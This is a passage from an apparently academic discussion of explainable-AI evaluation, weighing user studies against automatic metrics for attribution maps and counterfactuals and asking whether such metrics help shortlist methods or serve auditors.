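Evidence on feature mutual information is even less direct. JPEG size roughly measures how much detail a map contains, not how much the map reveals about the input. A blank map compresses best but would help nobody. Dinu and colleagues varied the number of features in their charts from 1 to 19 and found no evidence that it affected people's choices, which gives reason to doubt that simpler explanations are always more useful. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) similarly suggests that complexity metrics may not match what people consider simple. Neither point concerns the choice of features, which feature mutual information is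 meant to evaluate.

Similar research exists on counterfactuals, which are another kind of explanation. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals for qualities such as plausibility and understandability, and compared the ratings with seven automatic metrics. Across all 85, only one metric correlated significantly with overall quality (0.31), and the other correlations were below 0.1 in size. On data about mushrooms, people preferred counterfactuals that changed fewer features, but on data about obesity they did not. The study measured opinions rather than performance, so it does not establish which metrics predict usefulness, even for counterfactuals.

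### Metrics as a way to choose what to test

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez want their metrics to make user studies cheaper by narrowing down the explanations to test, not to replace those studies. A metric used this way does not have to predict usefulness precisely, because researchers make the final choice from the results of the user study.

However, if researchers use the scores to decide which methods to include in a user study, they may leave out the most useful one. If they test the two best-scoring methods out of six, and the scores are unrelated to usefulness, there is a two in three chance that the most useful method is left out, and the user study cannot show this. If the relationship is negative, as it may have been for deletion in Colin and colleagues' experiment, picking two methods at random would be better.

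Even a weak positive correlation between scores and usefulness makes scores slightly helpful for shortlisting methods. If the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the average usefulness of the shortlisted methods exceeds that of all candidates by r times the margin that a perfect metric would give. With r = 0.2, the gain is a fifth of that margin.

Whether it is worth using metrics to shortlist methods depends on the cost of testing them all with people. Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one method on one task with lay people costs $50, so cutting six methods to two would save $200 per task, which is hardly worth a large risk of discarding the best method. Shortlisting saves much more when the participants have to be radiologists, but the experiments above mostly recruited lay people, so they provide little evidence on whether metrics make good shortlists for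 experts.

A metric could also be used to set a minimum standard instead of to rank explanations. Baer and colleagues' results support this use, since explanations with large errors did worse, while the difference between 85% and 100% overlap may not have mattered. A minimum monotonicity score could filter out random attributions, which score about zero on average, but it would also filter out the Shapley values in the example of the two missed payments. So a low score is a good reason to examine an explanation more closely, but not to reject it automatically.

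Another defence of faithfulness metrics is that lay people are not the only users of attribution maps. An auditor checking whether the horse classifier relies on the copyright tag needs a map that shows the tag, even if that map is useless to someone looking for horses. This is a good argument for requiring faithfulness in an audit, and the husky and wolf experiment gives it some support. Participants had to discover a classifier's hidden reliance on the background. In the last session, those trained with Grad-CAM predicted the classifier's answers correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for those trained without explanations.

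But the argument does not show that a faithfulness metric will pick the best map for auditors. In that experiment, some of the least useful methods had the best deletion scores. Auditors may also ignore a good map. Nguyen and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues' finding that people debugging models relied heavily on the predicted labels rather than on attribution maps. The study by Nguyen and colleagues included 11 machine-learning experts, but they judged individual labels, just as the lay participants did. A proper test for auditors would plant known faults in several models and count the faults auditors found with each kind of map, including a placebo.
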